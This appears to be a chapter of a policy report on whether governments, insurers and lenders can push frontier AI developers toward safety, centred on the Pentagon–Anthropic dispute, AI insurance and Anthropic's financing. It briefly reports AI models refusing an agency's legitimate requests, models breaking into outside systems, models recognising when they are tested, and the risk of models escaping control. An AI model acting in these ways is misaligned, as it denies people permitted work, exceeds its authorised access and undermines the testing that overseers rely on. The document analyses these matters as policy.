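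NASA had much more power over its suppliers than any government has over AI developers. By a widely quoted estimate, the Apollo guidance computer used about 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963. NASA also generally paid contractors their costs plus a fee, so the cost of meeting its standards didn't come out of their profits.

A buyer that can set safety standards can still set bad ones. NASA chose to fill a spacecraft cabin with pure oxygen, and three astronauts died in 1967 when a fire broke out there during a ground test.

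### What the purchasing rules ask for

The main American rules on buying AI come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The EU offers model contract clauses, and Britain has drafted a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials, which it plans to build into public purchasing. None of these requires a supplier to have or follow a frontier safety framework.

| Rule | Status | What it mainly asks for | Closest it comes to frontier safety |
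|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | Binding on US agencies | Competition, value for money, and no training of commercial models on non-public government data without consent | Testing and monitoring of AI that affects people's rights or safety |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | Binding on US agencies | Truthful and politically neutral answers from language models | Documents such as model cards and usage policies |
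| GSA contract clause (March 2026) | Proposed | Permission to use a model for any lawful government purpose, and protection of government data | Nothing; it would limit restrictions that suppliers set |
| EU model clauses (updated March 2025) | Voluntary templates | Risk management, good data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Risk management for the system that the authority is buying |
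| UK AI Management Essentials (draft, November 2024) | Self-assessment, with a plan to use it in purchasing | Answers about how an organisation manages AI | Questions about how it assesses risk |

Some of these rules do protect third parties. If an American agency uses AI to help decide who gets a benefit, for example, the applicant has no contract with the developer, but OMB's rules require testing and human oversight. The fuller version of the EU clauses offers similar protection because it follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. However, these rules cover harm from the government's own use of a system. They don't address what other people could do with the same model, or the risk that it escapes the developer's control.

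The British tool draws partly on ISO/IEC 42001 and, like that certificate, focuses on processes rather than models. It is a self-assessment aimed mainly at smaller firms.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make frontier audits a condition of public purchases, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to require frontier developers to have explicit insurance cover for AI risks. If a losing bidder challenged a decision, an audit condition would be easier to defend than a vague demand for responsible AI, because every bidder could see what it had to produce. But they acknowledge that not all frontier developers sell to governments.

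### The Defense Department and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

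In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

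In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He said that if the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

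Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. Hegseth went further and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write advertisements for civilian planes.

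The GSA immediately suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform, and the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude. In early March the Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its own offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. But on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract language and told him they were "very close".

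### Two courts, two answers

The Defense Department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued, and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation went beyond the statute before her, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that any one of these grounds would have been enough.

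The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The two courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law-firm note, the appeals court did not dispute that the statute in the California case requires a bad motive, but found that the statute in its own case, a 2018 law on supply chain security, does not. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that both did. The appeals court also rejected Anthropic's free speech and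 due process claims, so the courts disagreed about more than the wording of the statutes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when legal commentator Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court overturned rulings that favoured the executive.

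For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Judge Lin's ruling against the wider measures also remains in effect.

### The government's argument

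The government argues that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should decide how the military fights. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier creates an operational risk if it can withhold, change or put conditions on a critical technology, even if it means no harm. Suppose an air-defence crew relied on Claude to sort radar signals, and the model refused because the task looked too much like autonomous warfare. The crew would have no time to negotiate. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call them in real time if it needed an exception.

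The department could also point to 2025, when Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The appeals court majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military work. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal test is what a supplier does.

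The details in Judge Lin's order weaken this argument but don't refute it. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On military systems, Anthropic can't see users' requests or change a model after delivery, and the department tests each new model before using it. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But commanders still have good reason to worry that a future model might refuse a request in a situation nobody had tested.

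This is a strong reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to tell thousands of contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

### A penalty for keeping a restriction

A government department that stops buying Claude is exercising market discipline, much like a lender that refuses to renew a loan. When the government orders other companies to stop buying, it is using a state power that no private customer has. That is closer to the power foreign supervisors had to keep Korean banks out of their markets.

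The dispute also shows that a powerful buyer can push a developer towards fewer safeguards. Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance were in its usage policy rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy, but a buyer could put the same pressure on either. If a safety framework required a developer to withhold a capability that the military wanted, the framework would conflict with an "any lawful use" clause in the contract.

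But other developers may not have to give up every restriction. OpenAI says its defence contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are as firm as Anthropic's, the department was punishing Anthropic for something other than its restrictions, perhaps its public criticism, as Judge Lin concluded. But OpenAI's terms may be weaker in practice. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI is a rival, and outsiders would need to see the full terms of both contracts to know whether OpenAI's are as firm.

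Michael was still defending the designation in November. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are broader restrictions than the two limits described in the court's order. He also said that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

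### How much money is at stake?

The government met most of the conditions for an effective penalty. It knew which term Anthropic had refused, cared about it, and was willing to withdraw all of its business. But that business was a small part of Anthropic's income. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, which Anthropic earned in little more than a day at its third-quarter rate. The agreement averaged at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of the roughly $35 billion Anthropic earned in the 12 months to September 2026.

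The agreement mattered more to Anthropic when the company signed it, because Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly since. In August 2025 the company put its annualised revenue at over $5 billion, so $100 million a year was then at most 2%. Google received an agreement with the same $200 million ceiling, but the yearly amount was about 0.03% of its parent company's 2024 revenue of $350 billion.

These figures leave out sales to civilian agencies and to contractors who use Claude in government work. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, though it made this estimate while trying to win a lawsuit. A loss of $2 billion in a year would be nearly 6% of its recent revenue, or 20 times the average yearly value of the defence agreement. Most of the government's power over Anthropic therefore came from its influence over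 other buyers.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing while the Defense Department was excluding it, but the full set of measures might still have hurt the company. Judge Lin blocked the wider ban within weeks, so contractors were mostly free to keep using Claude outside their defence work.

The Defense Department could also become a much bigger customer. Tomei and colleagues put the American military budget at $916 billion a year. If the department spent 1% of that on one developer's models, the bill would be $9.2 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's recent annual revenue. A developer that depended on the military for that much of its income would find it far harder to refuse the department's terms.

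## Can insurers penalise AI developers?

Unlike most corporate customers, an insurer that covers an AI developer has a financial reason to care about harm to third parties, because liability insurance pays people whom the policyholder has harmed. In late 2026, however, insurers sell developers very little cover for AI risks, and many are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

Even a willing insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay for. If a policy pays at most $50 million and an accident causes $5 billion of harm, the insurer has no stake in the other $4.95 billion. It also has little stake in harm that no court would hold the developer liable for.

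### How an insurer can change a company's conduct

Insurers have several ways to make a policyholder more careful, which Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects from other industries.

| Tool | Existing example | Possible use with an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Engineers from the nuclear insurer visit power plants | Testers attack a model before the insurer offers cover |
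| Premiums tied to safeguards | Nuclear plants pay a surcharge that depends on their inspection | A discount for passing an independent audit |
| Conditions on cover and claims | Cyber insurers require customers to use multi-factor authentication | No payment if the developer skipped a test it had promised to run |
| Refusal | Tankers carrying Iranian oil lost their liability insurance in 2012 | No cover for a developer without a safety framework |

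Insurers already inspect AI systems on a small scale. They often test a system in simulations before covering it, which amounts to an audit of the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Premiums are a weaker tool for influencing large developers. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that cover for AI catastrophes would cost roughly 6–10% of the policy limit each year. At 6%, a $50 million policy would cost $3 million a year, and a 20% discount for good safeguards would save the developer $600,000. That might pay for a basic outside audit, but it wouldn't persuade a company with revenue of $35 billion to delay a model.

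The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could help enforce the voluntary White House accord. If staff reported a safety problem internally, as the accord envisages, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's directors when someone later sued them. That would give directors a strong reason to fix the problem, but it could also give them a reason to discourage staff from reporting problems in writing.

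Refusing cover can be a powerful penalty. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Iran's oil exports plummeted when tankers lost their liability insurance, because nearly all major oil ports turn away ships without it. But the insurers withdrew because of American and European sanctions. And while tankers need insurance to use those ports, a frontier developer can release a model without insurance against a catastrophe.

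Smaller AI companies have less choice about buying insurance, because their customers sometimes demand proof of it. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that these companies must therefore adopt safeguards to win contracts, because they can't get insurance without them. All three have an interest in the argument, since Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and Trout works there. Still, the mechanism is plausible for a start-up that sells AI customer-service agents to banks.

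### Moral hazard and correlated losses

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, so its expected loss is $4 million. A safeguard that costs $1 million would cut the chance to 2% and save an expected $2 million. An uninsured developer has good reason to buy the safeguard, but a fully insured one saves nothing by buying it.

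The insurer can restore the incentive by lowering the premium by $2 million for developers that have the safeguard, but it must be able to check that the safeguard exists and works. It could also set a deductible, which makes the developer pay the first part of any loss. But a deductible small enough to attract developers may be too small to matter to a company with billions in the bank.

Correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once, are a separate problem. An insurer might cover 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. Premiums of $150 million should cover these claims comfortably.

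Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and they claim only if the model has a serious defect. Each year there is a 1% chance of 10,000 claims and a 99% chance of none. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but one bad year costs $10 billion, or about 67 years of premiums.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS compares the danger to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update from one security company disrupted businesses around the world. A flaw in a widely used model could similarly affect otherwise unrelated hospitals, employers and lenders.

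Both problems appear in a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. The association tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. AI failed three and raised significant difficulties on five others. One of the three failures was on information asymmetry, because a company knows far more about how it uses AI than its insurer does.

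### The exclusions

Many older business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and it worries them because they never charged for it. According to Aon, more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way.

Most American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The National Law Review describes three forms that an insurer can attach to a general liability policy, which covers a business when it injures people or damages their property.

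| Form | What it removes when generative AI causes the harm |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for a company's products and finished work |

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This number overstates how many customers have lost cover, because insurers file wording to get a state regulator's permission to use it and may never attach it to a policy. AIG, for example, says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, and warns that older exclusions,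 such as those for data breaches, can also block AI claims.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed one that would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover just because a claimant alleged that AI was involved. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents. It confirmed this on 10 July, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, so insurers were already worried about agents.

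The head of insurance brokerage at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step, and that Marsh would advise clients to look for another insurer if they did. Marsh has a commercial interest in selling cover, but its threat matters because an insurer that loses customers to a rival may drop the exclusion.

A blanket exclusion does not reward developers for following a safety standard. Suppose two developers each pay $2 million a year for general liability insurance, and one spends $200 million on safeguards while the other spends nothing. If their insurer attaches the CG 40 47 exclusion to both policies, both lose the same cover. An insurer could instead reward spending on safeguards by lifting the exclusion for a developer that passed an audit.

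Exclusions do remove moral hazard, because a company without insurance has to pay for its own accidents. But the company's incentive to be careful then comes from the threat of lawsuits, as it would if insurers didn't exist. Most of these exclusions also apply to businesses that use AI. If a recruitment agency loses its cover for AI, the developer suffers only if the agency then uses the developer's model less or asks for better terms.

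### Who sells cover for AI?

A few insurers and start-ups sell policies specifically for AI. Their limits are small compared with the size of the leading developers.

| Provider | What the policy covers | Reported limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by an AI model, such as accuracy below an agreed level | $50 million |
| AIUC | Losses from AI products; the voice company ElevenLabs is a customer | $50 million |
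| Armilla | Underperformance, invented answers and breaches of regulation | $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI | Not disclosed in these reports |

These policies are much closer to market discipline than an exclusion is. Munich Re, for example, agrees on an accuracy target for the model with the customer and pays if the model misses it. The insurer therefore has to examine the model before it can set a price. But a model's accuracy at screening mortgages is weak evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon. Some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most language models.

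$50 million is about half a day's revenue for Anthropic, based on the 12 months to September 2026. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount to settle a single copyright dispute. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, says the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it isn't available anywhere.

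According to the National Law Review, Anthropic's share prospectus also warns that any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, may lack the capacity (the money insurers are willing to put at risk) or expertise to cover the harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause. The company adds that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

A developer that can't buy much insurance loses little by displeasing insurers. It can also pay many claims itself. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Large technology companies often set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive can handle claims efficiently, but it won't discipline its owner.

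### When does insurance reduce harm?

In a 2025 paper, Trout argues that insurers could still make frontier AI safer. He did the research before joining AIUC, and the company didn't fund it. He notes that insurance can improve on a company's own caution only if something is already making the company too careless. Even then, the insurer's efforts would have to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

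He finds several reasons why AI developers may be too careless. Competition for market share rewards capability over safety. A company pays the full cost of its safety research, but rivals can get much of the benefit by copying it. One company's disaster could damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power, but each company would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. The company that races hardest may also underestimate the danger most.

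Insurers could correct some of this. An insurer that covered several developers would benefit when any of them avoided an accident, so it could fund safety research that no single developer would. It would also charge premiums now for a possible future catastrophe, while the developer's managers might prefer to focus on the next quarter.

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, severe accidents that harm third parties. Customers already push developers to reduce frequent small errors, as Tsoy's model of safety investment also suggests, so insurance would add less there. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless or improved their behaviour only slightly, while insurance for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

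Whether insurers would make the effort depends on the market. Trout finds that they do most to prevent losses when they have a few large customers, when they specialise in one industry, and when a single policy could cost them a great deal. Industry insiders told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders, have an especially good record because members pay for each other's accidents and can put pressure on careless ones.

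Insurers' incentives also depend on liability law. If victims have to prove that a developer was negligent, an insurer can save money by hiring good lawyers instead of preventing accidents. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, therefore favours strict liability, which makes the developer pay whether or not it was careless. After American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though new machinery and other reforms may explain part of the decline.

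Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI. Existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure, which include much of what people fear from advanced AI. Trout thinks a few insurers might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. He concludes that the benefits won't appear without government intervention, and recommends compulsory insurance for specific catastrophic risks, with a ban on using captives to meet the requirement.

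His paper relies largely on economic theory and doesn't estimate how much harm insurance would prevent. In 2025 he thought a $20 billion liability, roughly the most insurers could cover for one company, might bankrupt several AI start-ups, possibly including Anthropic. A company that expects to go bankrupt before paying its victims in full has less reason to be careful. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand and could pay such a claim, so the bankruptcy argument is weaker in its case, unless the catastrophe is far larger than anything insurers could cover.

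Deliberate misuse is harder for insurers to deal with than accidents. A burglar alarm helps an insurer because most burglars give up, but a skilled attacker may adapt to each new safeguard on an AI model. Insurers also couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction. Trout responds that measures that prevent smaller catastrophes should also make the worst ones less likely, which seems reasonable if both have similar causes.

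### The lesson of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the precedent insurers mention most often. The first significant policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and low limits. Insurers then removed digital losses from their ordinary policies and sold separate cover for them. Cyber insurance became a mainstream product only after about 20 years and a series of large data breaches.

CSIS argues that as the market matured, insurers learned to charge for the risk but didn't gain the means to make their customers safer. They could rarely inspect a customer's security, didn't systematically share data on incidents, and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check.

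This judgement draws on Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two American academics who are sceptical that insurers can regulate AI. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance the criminals. Some supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's risk of losing a lawsuit but made it less likely to learn from the attack.

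In an earlier paper, Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham identified another obstacle. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium the next year. Stronger competition therefore reduces what each insurer gains from preventing accidents.

Trout accepts much of this but thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. He recommends that AI insurers start with similar methods, because testing a live model is far cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor.

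He also points out that cyber insurers price the risk well overall. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost the world roughly $10 billion, including about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about $32 for every $100 of premiums that year. An insurer can make a good profit while its customers remain easy to hack, provided it charges enough or excludes the worst losses.

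AI insurers could make money in the same way, by charging according to a developer's size and how widely businesses use its models. Trout thinks even this would help, because developers would pay more as they took on more risk. The higher premiums might slow a reckless expansion. But a careful developer and a careless one of the same size would pay the same amount, so the premium would give neither a reason to follow a safety standard.

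AI insurers also have less time. If their market took as long to develop as cyber insurance, it would mature in the mid-2040s.

### Why nuclear insurance worked better

Private insurers at first refused to cover commercial nuclear power at a price electricity companies could afford. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required plants to carry insurance, made clear who would pay after an accident and capped total liability. The government would cover some losses beyond what private insurance covered. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers, so that one accident wouldn't ruin any of them.

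The pool employs nuclear engineers, who regularly inspect plants and help set each plant's surcharge. The surcharges correlate with reports by the government's nuclear regulator and with a safety index from the industry's oversight body, which suggests the insurers can tell safer plants from riskier ones. Most cyber insurers have struggled to do the same with their customers.

Insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected about one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor. A 1975 government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean an accident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure much closer. However, the study came out two years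 after the Three Mile Island accident, so if it used premiums set after 1979, the insurers may have already learned from that accident.

Trout credits insurers with part of the large fall in serious incidents at American nuclear plants. It is hard to say how large a part, because federal regulators also inspected the plants and could shut them down. Insurers have also been cautious about their own exposure, and their maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

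| Feature | American nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays after an accident | The law makes this clear in advance | Developers, business users and victims may have to argue it out in court |
| Requirement to insure | Yes | No general requirement for catastrophic risks |
| Pooled cover | Insurers share the risk, and plant operators have a mutual | Separate policies with small limits |
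| Limit on liability | Set by law | Mostly set by contracts, which don't bind third parties |
| Inspection | Insurers' engineers and a federal regulator | Some testing, with no general right of access for insurers |
| Where losses occur | Around one of roughly 100 known sites | Potentially at thousands of businesses at once |

CSIS thinks the last difference makes nuclear insurance a poor model for AI. A reactor accident happens in one place, and everyone knows which plant caused it. A flaw in an AI model could cause losses across many industries and countries, and it might take months to trace them to that flaw.

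This is a strong objection to using the nuclear system for every loss AI might cause. It applies less to Trout's proposal, which covers only catastrophes caused by a few frontier developers. Those companies are at least as easy to identify as nuclear plants, and they could form a mutual without waiting for the law to require one. But nuclear operators had a similar opportunity, and by Trout's account they didn't form an effective mutual until after Three Mile Island.

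AI insurers may find access harder to arrange than nuclear insurers, who can send an engineer into the plant. They often can't examine the models that matter most. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to its Mythos model because of what it can do in a cyberattack. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions, together with public tests that are now too easy for the best models, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The evaluators who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help, but insurers would need to see their detailed findings, some of which both companies have kept from the public.

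## Do investors and lenders penalise AI developers?

Lenders can discipline a bank because they supply most of its money and can take it back. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded with $92 of debt and $8 of capital. The lenders lose money if the assets fall in value by more than $8, and many of them are depositors who can withdraw their money within hours.

Shareholders have less reason to be careful, because they keep the gains but can lose only their stake. Suppose the bank can make a bet that is equally likely to raise its assets to 115 or cut them to 80.

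| | Assets | Lenders' share | Shareholders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Bet succeeds | 115 | 92 | 23 |
| Bet fails | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Average with the bet | 97.5 | 86 | 11.5 |

On average, the bet loses 2.5 overall, but shareholders gain 3.5 because lenders lose 6. Lenders who expect such a bet will demand more interest or stop lending.

AI developers get their money very differently. Anthropic had $6.2 billion of debt at the end of June, and its share price valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, according to WPXI. Its debt was therefore about 0.4% of its value. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) explains that this debt consists of notes that can turn into shares, and that Amazon holds them. Amazon therefore gains when Anthropic's value rises, much as a shareholder does.

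Anthropic has so little debt that its shareholders can't pass much of a loss on to lenders, which gives them some reason for caution. But a catastrophe could cost more than the whole company is worth, and outsiders would bear the rest of the loss. Unpaid victims would be in much the same position as the bank's lenders after a failed bet, except that they never agreed to lend and have no money to withdraw.

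Shareholders can't withdraw their money from the company. Someone who sells Anthropic shares gets cash from another investor, and Anthropic keeps what it raised. A lower share price hurts the company mainly when it next sells shares or uses them to pay staff.

### Do suppliers have a lender's interest?

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, equal to 60% of its value at listing. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months and roughly half by 2030. The commitments include at least $110 billion to Amazon and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business, Hindustan Times reports.

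A supplier that builds a data centre for Anthropic is a little like a lender, because it spends money now and relies on Anthropic's payments over many years. But it has less at risk than the full value of the contract. Suppose a supplier has a ten-year contract worth $100 billion, and Anthropic fails after two years, with $80 billion still to be paid. If the supplier can rent the same capacity to others at 70% of the price, it loses about $24 billion.

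Suppliers also benefit from Anthropic's growth. Amazon and Google own shares in the company, and any supplier would like to sell it more capacity. They have good reason to check that Anthropic can pay its bills, but little reason to want it to train fewer models.

Some investors do take on a lender's risk. In two large deals, separate companies borrow money to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, guarantees most of the debt. The rest is junior debt, whose holders depend on Anthropic's lease payments. The first deal included about $4.4 billion of junior debt at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the senior debt, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. The second included $18 billion of junior debt with a yield above 10%, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*.

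These investors charge for the risk that Anthropic won't pay. By the early 1990s, holders of American banks' subordinated bonds were charging for the same kind of risk. On the first deal, the extra 2.75 percentage points come to about $120 million a year. But investors who doubt that Anthropic will pay its bills don't necessarily worry about the safety of its models.

### What lenders and rating agencies look at

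Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller rival of Moody's, rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade. CoinGape reports that KBRA had only limited financial information, including revenue and internal forecasts, so it used a scoring system instead of a full financial model. Bond-fund managers expect Moody's, S&P and Fitch to give Anthropic a similar rating, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026).

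A rating below investment grade can make borrowing more expensive, because many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy such bonds. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk* puts the American market for lower-rated bonds at about $1.7 trillion, against $8.6 trillion for investment-grade corporate bonds. If rating agencies downgraded developers below investment grade for poor safety, the developers could lose access to most of the bond market.

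However, press accounts of Anthropic's ratings don't mention any assessment of safety. Bond investors say they worry about the company's lack of profit, enormous spending commitments, short history and dependence on one line of business, and about chipmakers guaranteeing loans to their own customers. Safety matters to a rating agency only if an accident could stop the company from repaying its debts.

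Banks could make safety a condition of a loan by adding a covenant, a promise that lets the lender demand early repayment if the borrower breaks it. In September a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion. The Business Times reports that the banks will drop some guarantees and security if Anthropic gets an investment-grade rating from two of the three main agencies. It mentions no safety condition, though the full agreement may contain other covenants.

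The interest rate on this loan also depends on Anthropic's credit rating. It ranges from a benchmark plus 0.75 percentage points, for an A rating, to the benchmark plus 1.25 points, for BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Even if Anthropic borrowed the full $15 billion, the difference would cost it $75 million a year, or about 0.1% of its annualised third-quarter revenue. Banks already offer loans whose interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets environmental targets, so they could tie a rate to a safety audit. But a difference this small would be as weak an incentive as a discount on an insurance premium.

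Lenders have no financial reason to charge more for the risk that AI kills everyone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. A lender who charged extra for the risk would never benefit from being right, and would lose business to lenders who ignored it.

### The November share sale

Public investors got their first chance to buy Anthropic shares after months of disclosed break-ins by AI models. The prospectus devoted 93 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In it, Anthropic also admitted that models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits how well it can assess their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The day before trading began, about 80 researchers, executives and academics published a statement calling Anthropic reckless, The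 National reports.

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. It sold them for $83, raising about $81 billion, and they closed the first day at $97.17. They fell 8.5% the next day, and on 24 November they closed at $81.90, slightly below the $83 offer price.

Anthropic's final price doesn't show whether investors cared about the break-ins. The company set its price range months after they became public, so the range may already have included a penalty. Demand was stronger than the range implied, but it might have been even stronger without the break-ins. The later fall in price doesn't prove that investors cared about safety either, because they were also worried about a possible AI bubble and Anthropic's spending.

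Investors may have ignored safety. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, valued the shares at $92 and emphasised uncertainties about growth, costs and competition. Or investors may have considered safety and decided that it justified only a small discount. If they saw a 5% chance of an incident that would halve the company's value, they would take 2.5% off the price, or about $2 a share. Nobody could identify that discount in a share that fell by more than $8 on its second day.

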